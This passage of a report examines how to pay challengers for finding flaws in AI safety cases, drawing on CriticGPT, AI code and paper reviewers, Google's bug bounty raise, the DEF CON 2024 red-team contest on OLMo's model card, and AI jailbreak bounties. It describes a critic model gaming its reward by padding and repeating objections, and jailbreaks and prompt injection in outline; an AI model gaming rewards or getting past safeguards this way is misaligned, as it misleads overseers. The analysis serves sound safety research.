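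Bonuses improved performance at spotting differences between pictures, but had little or no effect on transcribing handwriting, where workers already got 95 percent of words right, or heavily accented speech, where they got 75 percent right. Workers who spent longer proofreading found more typos (0.42 more per extra minute), but those who spent longer on either kind of transcription did no better. Accuracy on the speech task was apparently limited by what workers could hear rather than by effort.

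Finding deep flaws could be limited by skill in the same way. A larger prize would then do little to improve the work of a developer's current challengers, though it might attract better ones. Ho and colleagues recommend a small pilot at fixed pay to see whether people who spend longer do better work. A developer could run such a pilot with a few challengers before setting prices.

### How OpenAI measured nitpicks

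Research on AI critics comes closer to measuring defeater inflation, because raters have scored petty and false objections directly. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 trained to write criticisms of computer code.

The researchers first needed code with known flaws, so contractors inserted subtle bugs into answers from ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors also checked that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers didn't strictly enforce this. Each contractor then compared four criticisms of the code they had altered, three from AI models and one based on the contractor's own description.

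The rating form used a scale from 1 to 7 and asked whether each criticism:

- included the planted bug
- missed any clear and severe problem
- contained at least one nitpick, which OpenAI describes as a small, unhelpful complaint
- contained at least one fake problem
- was concise
- was good overall, compared with the others.

A fake problem is a kind of invalid report, and a nitpick is close to a trivial flaw. But the form didn't record how many a criticism contained, so a criticism with one obvious nitpick could score the same on that question as a criticism with ten.

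A second model, the reward model, learned to predict the contractors' overall ratings. Reinforcement learning then trained the critic to produce criticisms with higher predicted ratings. The contractors were instructed to prefer accurate, comprehensive, concise criticisms without nitpicks. CriticGPT's reward therefore discouraged trivial objections from the start, unlike a flat bounty per flaw.

The researchers added a search step when the critic was in use. The program generated 28 candidate criticisms of each answer, repeatedly forcing the model to quote another piece of code and comment on it, and chose the candidate with the highest value of

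*r* + λ*n*

where *r* is the predicted rating, *n* is the number of quoted passages with comments, and λ sets how much each one adds. In effect, λ is a price per flaw on top of a payment for quality. The four settings they tried gave averages of two, three, four and five comments. Raising λ made criticisms more comprehensive, but it also brought in more nitpicks and invented bugs. McAleese and colleagues used an average of four comments for most results and said they didn't know which balance was best.

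Contractors preferred CriticGPT's criticisms to human ones 63 percent of the time on naturally occurring bugs. On planted bugs, they preferred the AI critics' work more than 80 percent of the time. The researchers also ran CriticGPT on answers that a first human rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors agreed in 24 percent of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating, compared with 6 percent when a second person rated such answers without a criticism.

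Humans still produced far fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than either AI model. CriticGPT produced fewer than ChatGPT, and people working with CriticGPT produced more than people working alone but fewer than either model. Humans probably did better partly because they made fewer comments. They also missed more planted bugs, and they spent a median of 50 minutes on each criticism. CriticGPT sometimes overstated how serious a problem was, even though it wasn't rewarded for severity.

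### A reward that more objections could only raise

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) accidentally found a close AI parallel to pay per flaw while training models to compare two answers, criticise them and choose the better one. They first rewarded recall, the share of the human critics' points that the model also made, so an extra objection could raise the score but never lower it.

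The model began to write far too many criticisms. Its reward rose while its performance on separate tests fell. The researchers switched to F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's own points that match a human's:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An objection that matched nothing now reduced the score. After longer training, though, the model started repeating identical criticisms, a crude form of splitting. The reward for its criticisms rose again while its choices between answers got worse. Wang and colleagues then had the scoring program check for repeated arguments first. They mention these failures briefly and give no rates, so the episode shows that such failures can happen but not how often.

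Their main experiments also show why rewarding a correct verdict isn't enough. When the models chose the better answer, their criticism was still flawed 26 percent of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of these criticisms were false, and others were true but petty and missed the main fault.

### AI code reviewers since 2025

OpenAI's later code reviewer puts precision first. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that engineers will ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms. A comment is worth making, in their account, if

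*pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F* > 0

where *p* is the chance that it is correct, *S* is what a correct comment saves, *V* is the cost of checking it and *F* is the damage from a false alarm. Engineers changed their code in response to 52.7 percent of the reviewer's comments. That is a reasonable sign of usefulness, but an engineer may also change code because the change is easy.

The same formula gives a different balance for safety cases. Suppose finding a deep flaw is worth $100,000 to the developer, checking an objection costs $5,000 and a false alarm does another $300 of damage. The objection is worth raising if it has more than about a 5 percent chance of being right. If finding a misprint is worth $100, reporting it isn't worthwhile when the report costs more than that to process, even if the report is certain to be right. A developer should therefore tolerate many failed deep objections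 but very few trivial ones, and can't do so with a single precision target for all reports.

Recent tests still show a trade-off between precision and recall. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compared AI reviewers' comments with 1,505 reference comments. Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max, matched 23 to 29 percent of the reference comments (recall), but only 7 or 8 percent of its own comments matched one (precision). Codex had a precision of 28 percent and a recall of 5 percent. The system that the paper introduces did better on balance, with a precision of 25 to 38 percent and a recall of 12 to 20 percent. A comment can be right without matching the reference list, so the precision figures understate how many comments were valid.

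Instructions alone can greatly shift the balance between missed errors and false objections. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), GPT-4o judged whether short programs met their requirements. On one set of problems, asking it to explain its judgment as well reduced the number of faulty programs it accepted from 19 to 0, but raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451. That is about 14 extra false rejections for each additional faulty program caught.

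Researchers now count and report worthless comments. *CR-Bench* (2026) adds the number of bugs found to the number of valid suggestions, then divides the total by the number of "noise" comments, which are false, irrelevant or insignificant. For a safety case, it would be better to count false and trivial comments separately. By November, *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) had found that even the strongest reviewer it tested detected only about a third of known defects.

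Filtering can remove much of the noise. The system in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) scores each comment from 1 to 7 on whether it is a nitpick, whether the problem is real and how severe it is. It discards comments that score 4 or less on either of the first two, keeps a fixed number of the most severe, and then drops any that only one AI reviewer raised. In a review of a safety case, however, that last step could discard an objection about a deep flaw that only one challenger had the skill to notice.

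### AI reviewers of scientific papers

Reviewing a scientific paper is more like reviewing a safety case than reviewing code is, because the reviewer has to judge whether evidence supports a claim. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' referees and three AI models. For each one, a scientist judged whether it was correct, then how significant it was on a scale from 0 to 2, then whether it had enough evidence.

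Criticisms from each paper's best-rated human referee were correct 92 percent of the time, compared with 82 to 86 percent for the AI models. But the AI models' correct criticisms were more significant, averaging 1.53 to 1.61 against the referee's 1.39. GPT-5.2's criticisms passed all three tests 60 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the best-rated referee's. AI critics have improved greatly since 2024, when they were clearly pettier than human critics, although the tasks differ. The AI models were also limited to five criticisms per paper, which gave them a reason to leave out weak ones, while the referees had no limit.

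Kim and colleagues then used a benchmark built from 78 papers to test different limits. Here precision is the share of the AI reviewer's criticisms that an AI judge rated correct, significant and well supported, and recall is the share of the referees' strongest criticisms that the AI reviewer also made.

| Model and tool | Limit | Criticisms per paper | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
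| Claude Opus 4.7, CMU Paper Reviewer | 5 | 4.7 | 71% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAIReview | None | 18.6 | 58% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4, CMU Paper Reviewer | 5 | 3.6 | 94% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4, CMU Paper Reviewer | 15 | 7.4 | 95% | 42% |

With Claude, the tool without a limit produced 14 more criticisms per paper but recovered only two percentage points more of the referees' strongest points. The two tools differ in other ways too, so the limit may not fully explain this result. With GPT-5.4, the tighter limit reduced recall considerably and did not improve precision. A limit seems to help when a reviewer has weak objections to leave out. GPT-5.4 used only about half of the 15 criticisms it was allowed, but it was not rewarded for adding more.

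Of the scientists' 260 comments on the AI models' weaknesses, 100 were about criticisms that ignored a field's norms or made excessive demands. In one such criticism, GPT-5.2 faulted a particle physics paper for not publishing details that physicists at CERN normally keep internal. Another 37 comments were about claims that something was missing when the paper contained it, like the invented complaint about the login system. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at a large AI conference in which participants also commonly complained about nitpicking, though they complained more about poor judgment of a paper's novelty and importance.

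The experts also found severity hard to judge. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on its correctness 86 percent of the time but on its significance only 60 percent. A programme that weighted payments by severity would depend on judgments of significance.

### Trained models and paid people

Rewarding a model in training is different from paying a person. Training makes the model more likely to produce outputs like the ones that scored well, and this change remains after the reward stops. A person can change how they work within hours of seeing new pay rates and, unlike a model, needs income and can leave for a better offer. Pay also affects who takes part, so a flat bounty per flaw might fill a programme with people who are good at finding misprints, even if no individual changes how they work.

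Training also tests a huge number of outputs against the same scoring rule, and can find loopholes that most people would be too embarrassed to use, such as filing the same objection ten times. AI results are therefore a good way to look for weaknesses in a payment rule before money is at stake, but a poor guide to how many challengers would exploit those weaknesses, or at what price.

### An experiment with a real safety case

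None of these experiments paid experts to attack a real safety case, but their methods could be combined to do so. Researchers could plant one deep flaw and several trivial ones in a copy of a real case, randomly assign challengers to different payment rules, and record what each group found and where it looked.

Such an experiment would be expensive. The people compared with CriticGPT needed 50 minutes per criticism. If a deep search takes 40 hours and succeeds one time in four, as in the earlier invented example, testing one payment rule with 50 challengers would take 2,000 hours and cost $300,000 at $150 an hour. The challengers would find the planted flaw about 12 times. The choice of flaw would also matter, since McAleese and colleagues found that their planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to catch than the natural bugs in their comparison set.

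## A natural experiment: Google raises its top bug rewards

Google came close to running part of such an experiment in July 2024, though on software flaws. The company raised the rewards in its main bug bounty, the Google and Alphabet Vulnerability Reward Program, which had barely changed since 2013. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, compared the bugs that arrived before and after. (This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who trained AI critics.)

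All six authors were affiliated with Google, which gave them access to its internal records. One of them, Krzysztof Kotowicz, also co-wrote the announcement of the new rewards. According to the announcement, quoted in TechRadar's *Google reveals major increase in bug bounty rewards*, bugs were taking much longer to find because Google's systems had become more secure. That fits the earlier calculation of how large a prize a deep search needs.

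### What Google changed

Google sets its rewards with a table. The rows list kinds of attack, and the columns, called tiers, list kinds of target. Google's current rules define Tier 0 sites as those where a critical flaw could let an attacker take over a user's account or run code on the user's system. The lowest tier covers low-priority applications and companies that Google has bought. These are some of the maximum rewards before and after the change:

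| Flaw | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code on a Google server | Most sensitive | $31,337 | $101,010 |
| Unrestricted access to files or a database | Most sensitive | $13,337 | $75,000 |
| Running code in a user's browser | Most sensitive | $7,500 | $20,000 |
| Other valid security flaws | Most sensitive | $500–$7,500 | $5,000–$15,000 |
| Running code in a user's browser | Lowest priority | $100 | $200 |

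Wang and colleagues describe the lowest tier as unchanged, which is nearly right. However, the $100 rewards doubled, and Google moved the more sensitive acquisitions into a new column with higher rewards.

The highest reward rose from 313 to 505 times the lowest. Both ratios are far above the 80-to-1 break-even in the earlier invented example, so the change doesn't show what happens when a programme with flat pay adopts severity weighting. Google already had steep weighting and made it steeper, while also paying more for almost everything. The minimum reward for minor flaws in the most sensitive applications rose tenfold, one of the largest increases.

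Google also began adjusting rewards based on the quality of the report. A poor report now earns half the listed amount, and an exceptional one earns one and a half times the listed amount. To count as exceptional, a report must include a root cause analysis and a proposed fix.

### How the study measured the effect

Wang and colleagues counted bugs from January 2023 to December 2024, covering 18 months before the raise and six months after it. Their "treated" group contains 957 bugs from 487 researchers in the main programme and the Google Cloud programme, which split off in October 2024 with similar rewards. The comparison group contains 367 bugs from 199 researchers in two Google programmes whose posted rewards stayed about the same, one for abuse of Google's products and one for its open-source software.

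The researchers left out bugs from special events and grants, which Google often aims at its best outside bug hunters. They expected this to make the raise look less effective, because a large event in October 2024 and a grant in December probably drew people away from ordinary bug hunting.

Their simplest method compares the average number of bugs per month before and after the raise. It can't separate the effect of the raise from the effects of other changes in the second half of 2024, such as new software with new bugs.

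Wang and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design to try to isolate the effect of the raise. They fitted one line to the monthly counts before July 2024 and another to the later counts, then measured the gap between the two lines in July. If nothing else changed abruptly that month, the gap is the effect of the raise. But bugs can take months to find, so the counts may not jump immediately even if researchers start working harder at once. For this reason, they also tested whether the later line was steeper.

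Finally, they calculated elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in average pay per bug. If pay doubles and the number of bugs rises by 20 percent, the elasticity is 0.2.

### More bugs, but no clear jump

The treated programme received about 13 more bugs a month after the raise, an increase of 37 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 22, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the increase. The comparison programmes received 11 percent more bugs than before.

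| Bugs in the treated programme | Per month before | Per month after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | about 35 | about 48 | +37% |
| High or critical severity | about 10 | about 16 | +55% |
| High merit | 1.50 | 4.67 | +211% |
| Tier 0 | 0.33 | 3.33 | +900% |

The discontinuity design gives nearly the same estimate for all bugs, 13 a month, but the interval runs from −2.5 to 28.6. The change in slope is similarly uncertain, and more robust versions of both tests found no significant effect. Six months of data is very little for this method.

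Wang and colleagues also tracked the difference between the treated and comparison programmes over time, then repeated the comparison as if each comparison programme had received the raise instead. The difference widened after the real raise but not after the pretend ones. With only three programmes, they treat this as a visual check rather than a formal test.

Publicity from the launch of the Cloud programme may have attracted bug hunters and so contributed to the overall increase. When Wang and colleagues removed all Cloud bugs, about 500 were left and the total no longer rose. The December grant could also explain this, since Google offered it to top researchers in the main programme but not in the Cloud one. The increases in Tier 0 and high-merit bugs are more reliable findings because they remained significant without Cloud.

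The elasticity for all bugs was 0.21, which implies that average pay per bug rose by nearly 180 percent to get 37 percent more bugs. The estimate for high-severity bugs was only slightly higher, at about 0.25. It implies that average pay for those bugs more than tripled, and that Google's spending on them grew about fivefold for 55 percent more bugs. Google therefore paid roughly seven times the old average reward for each additional high-severity bug. If the old volume is a fair guide, more than half of the extra money went to bugs that researchers would have reported at the old rates.

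The elasticity for Tier 0 bugs was 7.24, but there were so few of them that the confidence interval runs from 2.2 to 32.4. The monthly averages amount to six bugs in the 18 months before the raise and 20 in the six months after. If researchers had found nine in the earlier period, the elasticity would have been about 4.6. But even the bottom of the interval is far above the estimate for all bugs, so the difference is probably real.

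Average pay for a Tier 0 bug rose from $7,417 to $16,626. Google therefore spent about $53,000 more a month on Tier 0 bugs and got three more of them, at under $18,000 for each additional bug. A developer that values a deep flaw at $100,000, as in the earlier examples, would gladly pay that.

### Did the money buy depth?

A bug's tier describes the site it was found on. Google now pays up to $20,000 for a flaw that lets an attacker run code in a user's browser on a Tier 0 site and $200 for the same kind of flaw on the least important sites, even if both take equally long to find. The tenfold increase in Tier 0 bugs shows that researchers looked where Google most wanted them to, but not that they searched harder or found subtler flaws.

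Some of the increase could also come from labelling. The top column of the old table covered applications that let someone take over a Google account. The new one covers Tier 0 sites and anything with "global impact", such as a flaw in Google code that a large part of the web uses. If reviewers started to count global impact as Tier 0 only after the raise, a few bugs would have moved up without any change in what researchers found. That would affect the comparison because the earlier period had only six bugs.

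A bug's tier can depend partly on the researcher's work. According to Google's *Our Rewards Philosophy*, the panel rates a bug in a lower-tier application higher if the report shows that it could do as much damage as a breach of a higher-tier one. Tracing a minor weakness through to a major system is much like finding a deep flaw in a safety case. The study doesn't separate such bugs from ordinary flaws on Tier 0 sites.

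High merit, a label that reviewers give to reports of exceptional quality, seems closer to a measure of depth, and Wang and colleagues say that it often indicates novelty too. But Google introduced the bonus for exceptional reports together with the higher rewards. A researcher who would previously have sent a bare description now had a reason to add a root cause analysis and a fix, which could earn the label for the same bug. Better reports help the engineers who read them, but they don't show that researchers searched more deeply. The size of the increase is also less certain than it appears in the table, because an earlier version of the paper put the later figure at 5.66 a month instead of 4.67.

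Severity is the best of the three measures for this purpose, and it changed least. The number of high-severity bugs rose mainly because the total number of bugs did. Their share of the total rose from roughly 28 to 32 percent, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.20). There is also no clear sign in the study that steeper rewards reduced minor findings. The number of bugs in the lowest tier rose too, although that increase could also be chance. This isn't very surprising, because Google had raised the minimum reward for minor flaws in its most sensitive applications from $500 to $5,000.

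The study therefore gives good evidence that higher rewards for chosen targets attract attention to them, but much weaker evidence that widening the pay gap between severe and minor flaws leads people to find deeper ones. A cleaner test would raise the top rewards and lower the bottom ones so that average pay stayed the same.

The finding about targets is still useful for safety cases. A developer could mark in advance the two or three claims that carry most of the argument and pay more for flaws in them. In the invented case of the AI agent, the claim that the monitor stops nearly all sabotage would be in Tier 0 and the typography of the summary in Tier 3. It is easier to agree on where an objection is aimed than on how significant it is, which even experts often dispute. But a misprint in the monitor's success rate would also be in Tier 0. Google avoids this problem by basing rewards on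 the kind of attack as well as the target. The developer would also have to choose the right claims, because a flaw in one that nobody thought important would earn little unless reviewers raised its tier, as Google's panel can.

### Who found the additional bugs

Wang and colleagues divided the researchers into veterans, who had submitted a report before the raise, and newcomers, who submitted their first one afterwards. Veterans found fewer bugs in total after the raise. Some decline is normal as people leave, and this one was about as large as in earlier six-month periods. But veterans found more Tier 0 and high-merit bugs, which suggests that they could already find such bugs before the raise and now thought the effort worthwhile.

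Newcomers accounted for much of the overall increase because a small group of them were unusually productive in their first six months. The group included several people, so the result doesn't depend on one exceptional person. The number of people submitting a first report each month did not rise noticeably in 2024, and most newcomers never found a real bug.

Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants are "incidental" researchers, who come across bugs during other work and respond little to pay. "Professional" researchers rely on bug hunting for much of their income and go where it pays best. This matches the earlier prediction that skilled people switch first when the reward for deep flaws rises. But the records don't cover participants' experience or their work for other companies, so the productive newcomers might have been more skilled, worked longer hours or moved from a competitor's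 programme.

If researchers moved to Google's program from elsewhere, others lost some of the work that Google gained. That would be a serious limitation for safety cases, since few people have the skills to attack one. A single developer could attract the best challengers by paying more, but if every developer did so, they might mostly raise the pay of the same few people until others had time to learn.

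### Reports that left no trace in the data

The study counts only bugs that Google's engineers confirmed as vulnerabilities, after merging duplicates. Most reports to Google never lead to a confirmed bug. If the raise had doubled the number of invalid reports, the results above would be the same, but the engineers would have had to read all the extra reports. The steady number of newcomers in 2024 is mildly reassuring because it includes people whose reports failed, but it doesn't show whether each person sent more reports.

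Google has some protection against the other forms of defeater inflation. Its panel usually pays once per root cause, which removes most of the gain from splitting one flaw into several reports. The panel also works out the most dangerous attack scenario itself, so researchers gain little by exaggerating severity. When in doubt, though, it pays the higher amount. This rule is generous to honest researchers, but challengers would learn to create doubt if a developer applied it to safety cases, where the severity of a flaw is often unclear.

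Average pay can also change for reasons unrelated to the posted rates. In the comparison programmes, it rose by 76 percent, from $1,783 to $3,142 per bug, although the rates stayed about the same. Google (2025) reported a 40 percent increase in total payouts from the abuse programme in 2024. Perhaps researchers there found more serious bugs that year. Part of the increase in the treated programme's average pay might therefore have happened without the raise, which makes the elasticities uncertain too.

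### After 2024

The main results stop before AI-written reports became widespread, but an appendix follows the counts through September 2025. Although the total in the treated programme kept growing, Tier 0 and high-merit bugs tapered off later in the year. Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers had found many of the accessible ones in late 2024, which would fit the declining discovery rates that Maillart and colleagues found on HackerOne. A burst of deep objections in the first few months might be enough for a single safety case, but a developer that keeps changing its system would have to keep paying.

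More newcomers arrived in 2025 as well, including more who found real bugs. This could be a delayed response to the raise, or AI tools may have made it easier to start. The comparison programmes were no longer a good baseline by then, because Google had added AI products to the abuse programme and researchers were finding bugs in them. The open-source programme stopped accepting reports of product flaws on October 1, 2026, after what *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) describes as a wave of invalid AI-generated reports.

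Google's later changes to other programmes were closer to a pure increase in steepness. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that in 2026 the company raised its top Android reward from $1 million to $1.5 million and cut standard payments for Chrome bugs, some to a tenth of the previous amount. The reward for a memory safety bug in Chrome now starts at $500 and grows with evidence that an attacker could reach and exploit the bug. Google also asked for short reports that contain a working demonstration, because AI has made long write-ups effortless to produce. Objections to the reasoning in a safety case can rarely include such a demonstration.

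## Paid flaw-finding on AI models: the 2024 DEF CON trial and company bounties since

At the DEF CON hacking convention in Las Vegas in August 2024, hackers competed for money by looking for flaws in an AI developer's description of its own model. AI Village, the convention's AI security group, organised the two-day contest, called Generative Red Team 2. The 495 participants filed 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 prize pool. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the contest from the judges' side.

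The contest resembled a search for defeaters more than an ordinary bug bounty does, because participants had to argue that the developer's claims were wrong.

### A model card as a crude safety case

The target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit. A second model, WildGuard, was meant to filter out harmful requests. The judges came from the institute and from UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation. For the event they prepared a model card, a short public document that stated OLMo's intended uses and gave benchmark scores as evidence that it was fit for them. Participants looked for gaps between the stated uses and that evidence.

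The judges made the card easy to attack. They left out many details and were deliberately overconfident, claiming that OLMo supported all common uses of a language model. Someone writing a real safety case would claim less, so flaws would be harder to find.

Many of the card's claims were statistical. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, a participant's account published by a Georgetown University research centre, gives the example of a claim that the model would refuse at least 95 percent of toxic questions about members of minority groups. One bad answer doesn't contradict that. If the true refusal rate is exactly 95 percent and someone asks 100 such questions, chosen at random, the chance of at least one bad answer is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 percent. The chance of ten or more is less than 3 percent, so that result would be much better evidence against the claim.

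McGregor and colleagues therefore distinguish a single example (one prompt that produces a bad answer) from a systematic flaw (a pattern of failures that the card should disclose).

### How the judges sorted reports

Before the event, the judges explained in AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* that a report would earn a bounty if it led them to change the documentation. They warned that they didn't want small collections of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent.

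AI Village's *Rubric* set out three grades for each report:

- Significance: whether the report described a violation that warranted a change to the card or the model.
- Consistency: whether the published tests already covered the behaviour, and if so, whether the report agreed with them.
- Evidence: whether the participant had put together a sound set of examples, and whether the resulting figures supported the argument.

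The ideal report gave sound evidence of a violation in an area that nobody had tested. Participants who disputed an existing test had to meet a higher standard of proof. The higher standard is a sensible defence against weak reports, but in a safety case it would also make some of the most valuable objections harder to prove. In the invented case of the AI agent, the deep flaw concerned a trial that the company had already run.

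The organisers worried about being swamped with reports, and the rubric let them reply with just three letter grades if they were short of time. A judge first made quick checks, and only reports that passed received a full review, which McGregor and colleagues compare to a small peer review. Judges returned most reports after the quick checks because the flaw was insignificant, usually with a standard reply. They most often rejected a report because the participant had given a single example of a kind of failure they already knew about.

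Judges found several reports invalid when spot checks showed that the data didn't support the participant's argument. They could check because the software recorded every prompt and answer, which also kept participants from submitting the failures and hiding the successes.

### Fifty dollars for one bad answer

After half a day of judging, the panel raised the reward tenfold, to $500, for showing that the card had to change, according to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*. It also added a $50 tier for a single prompt that produced a violation. The judges reviewed all the earlier reports and paid more than 20 bounties of $50, mostly for jailbreaks. They then barred jailbreaks from the $50 tier, although a systematic one could still earn $500.

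Twenty payments of $50 total only $1,000, so the bigger problem was how many reports the tier could attract. The judges pointed out that if a model behaves properly 99 percent of the time, someone who keeps guessing will find one failure per 100 attempts on average. At $50 per failure, each attempt earns an average of 50 cents, and a participant can keep getting paid without learning anything new about the model. McGregor and colleagues write that the tier "opened the floodgates" to jailbreaks that people could mass-produce.

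Without the ban on jailbreaks, the new prices would have favoured systematic work only for some participants, because an experienced jailbreaker could probably produce ten single examples faster than one systematic report. The ban excluded the one kind of example that was both plentiful and quick to produce, and left the $50 tier open to newcomers who found other kinds of flaw.

### The engineer who stayed

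McGregor and colleagues follow one participant, a security engineer, through these changes. The engineer first submitted single jailbreaks and was frustrated when the judges rejected them. The $50 tier helped, but the ban on jailbreaks frustrated the engineer again. After several discussions with the judges, the engineer produced systematic demonstrations that won two $500 bounties, and then a $1,000 bonus for the "greatest body of work". The engineer earned $2,350 in total, nearly a third of all the money paid. If the remaining $350 came from the $50 tier, it paid for seven single examples.

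The judges believe the engineer would have given up without both the early $50 payments and the later, stricter rule. This fits the earlier suggestion that paying for small finds can fund learning cheaply for the first day or two.

But this is the judges' impression of one person, and the engineer had help besides the payments. McGregor and colleagues say the event would have failed if staff hadn't been able to talk participants through their problems in person. A developer who copied the $50 tier in an online programme without those conversations might get only the jailbreaks. For online programmes, the judges recommend a reputation system that screens participants by their past success. They would also keep some limited recognition for single examples.

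### The researcher who attacked the card

The participant who wrote the CSET account also started with a jailbreak and earned a first bounty for it, after the judges suggested adding statistics. The participant found the $500 tier confusing until an organiser explained the event's purpose, which made it clear that the real target was the model card.

OLMo's model card described the model's intended uses so broadly that they seemed to include legal advice. OLMo readily gave such advice, and some of it was false. The researcher reported eight prompts and how often each produced misinformation. The judges said the report was promising but needed 20 prompts, so the researcher wrote 12 more. The judges then changed the card to rule out relying on the model for professional advice, and the report won the prize for best single submission.

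One more jailbreak would only have confirmed that the filter sometimes failed, which the institute already knew. The legal finding was a deep flaw in the sense that it concerned a whole class of uses and changed what users would read before relying on the model.

The flaw was not especially hard to find, though. The judges' advice before the event listed strategies from easy to hard, starting with hazardous uses such as medical advice. The institute had already disclaimed legal advice in a separate document that participants didn't see. The report was therefore more useful for correcting an omission in the card than for giving the developer new information.

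Most participants ignored the easy strategy and reported ways of getting past the safeguards, although the judges had said systematic jailbreaks were harder than the other suggestions. DEF CON attracts people who enjoy breaking through defences, and habit may have influenced what they looked for at least as much as the prices did. The judges changed the rewards, tiers and eligibility rules within a day while also coaching participants, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the tenfold raise.

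### What the jailbreaks had in common

While processing the reports, the judges discovered that they had connected WildGuard to OLMo more permissively than they had expected. When the filter flagged a request, the system prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, rather than inserting a guaranteed refusal. This made the system more vulnerable to jailbreaks, and many reports reflected this directly or indirectly. Participants couldn't see the setting, so they couldn't have reported it as the cause.

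Here many small findings pointed to one large flaw, as the nine similar tests did in the review of Google DeepMind's safety case. A developer that refuses to pay for single examples still has a reason to record them and look for clusters. It doesn't need to pay for each one, because the hundredth example of a known pattern adds very little, and a sample would probably have revealed the setting.

An earlier OpenAI contest had less success with single examples. *AI Safety Bounties*, a 2023 report by the think tank Rethink Priorities, describes how users sent OpenAI problematic answers from ChatGPT. The company received 1,500 entries and gave 20 prizes of $500 in credit for its services. One researcher thought that no entry had taught OpenAI's staff anything both new and important, and blamed the contest's design. This researcher would require future entrants to submit a portfolio of examples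 that pointed to one specific problem. The DEF CON judges set nearly the same requirement when they asked for 20 prompts about legal advice.

### Rewards for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic and OpenAI have since set much stricter standards than the DEF CON judges did. In their bounties for finding ways to misuse a model, they pay the most for universal jailbreaks, which get past the model's safeguards across a wide range of forbidden requests.

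In August 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes the test, which used a prototype of the company's filters. Participants received ten forbidden questions, and a jailbreak counted as universal only if it got the model to answer all ten in detail. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the test.

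A public challenge followed in February 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Anthropic paid $55,000 to four teams. One team had a universal jailbreak, one had a borderline universal one, and two had passed all eight levels with several separate jailbreaks. The payout averages about $162 per participant and 18 cents per interaction, so Anthropic got a lot of searching for little money. Most participants presumably joined for interest or reputation, since the odds of payment were poor.

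By May 2025 the maximum was $25,000, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, and by June 2026 it was $35,000. OpenAI has run similar programmes for biological risks. The terms below come from its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) and its July 2026 notice making the programme permanent.

| Model and date | Test | Universal jailbreak | Lesser results |
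|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Ten questions, one prompt | $25,000 to the first | $10,000 to the first team to clear all ten with several prompts; smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Five questions, one prompt | $25,000 to the first | Smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | A biosafety challenge set by OpenAI | $50,000 | Smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion |

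Like DEF CON's $50 tier, the discretionary awards can reward someone who is making progress, but a challenger can't count on them when deciding whether to start. The fixed $10,000 prize in 2025 was a clearer promise, but OpenAI didn't list it the following year.

These programmes also limit who can take part. OpenAI accepts people by application and requires a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic invited researchers to its May 2025 programme so that it could give them timely feedback, which the DEF CON participants had also depended on. A small, selected group submits few worthless reports regardless of bounty size. But outsiders can't see which findings the companies accepted or rejected, so they can't tell whether the standards are too strict or too lenient.

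### OpenAI's bounty for unsafe products

Both companies keep jailbreaks out of their ordinary public bounties. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a public Safety Bug Bounty for harmful behaviour in its products that isn't a conventional security flaw. It covers, for example, prompt injection, in which text from an attacker takes control of a user's AI agent. The harmful behaviour must be reproducible at least 50 percent of the time. Problems outside the listed categories may qualify case by case if they lead directly to harm and the researcher can suggest discrete steps to fix them.

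The top reward at launch was $7,500, for what SecurityWeek describes as consistently reproducible problems of high severity. Quinn reports in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* that within a few days OpenAI had paid for two findings, at an average of $500. Its older security bounty had paid for 417 findings, with a recent average of $591 and a maximum of $100,000. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that OpenAI has since raised its bug bounty payouts and added bonuses, and that an exceptional critical finding can now earn up to $172,000.

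By June 2026 the safety programme's count had reached only six, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do good effectively. The average payment over the previous three months was $250, the lowest the programme allows. According to the post, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's products are already fairly robust, but too few people may know about the bounty, or the company may interpret its rules narrowly to save money. The count can't show which explanation is right, because OpenAI doesn't publish its reasons for accepting or rejecting reports.

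### The objection to high bars

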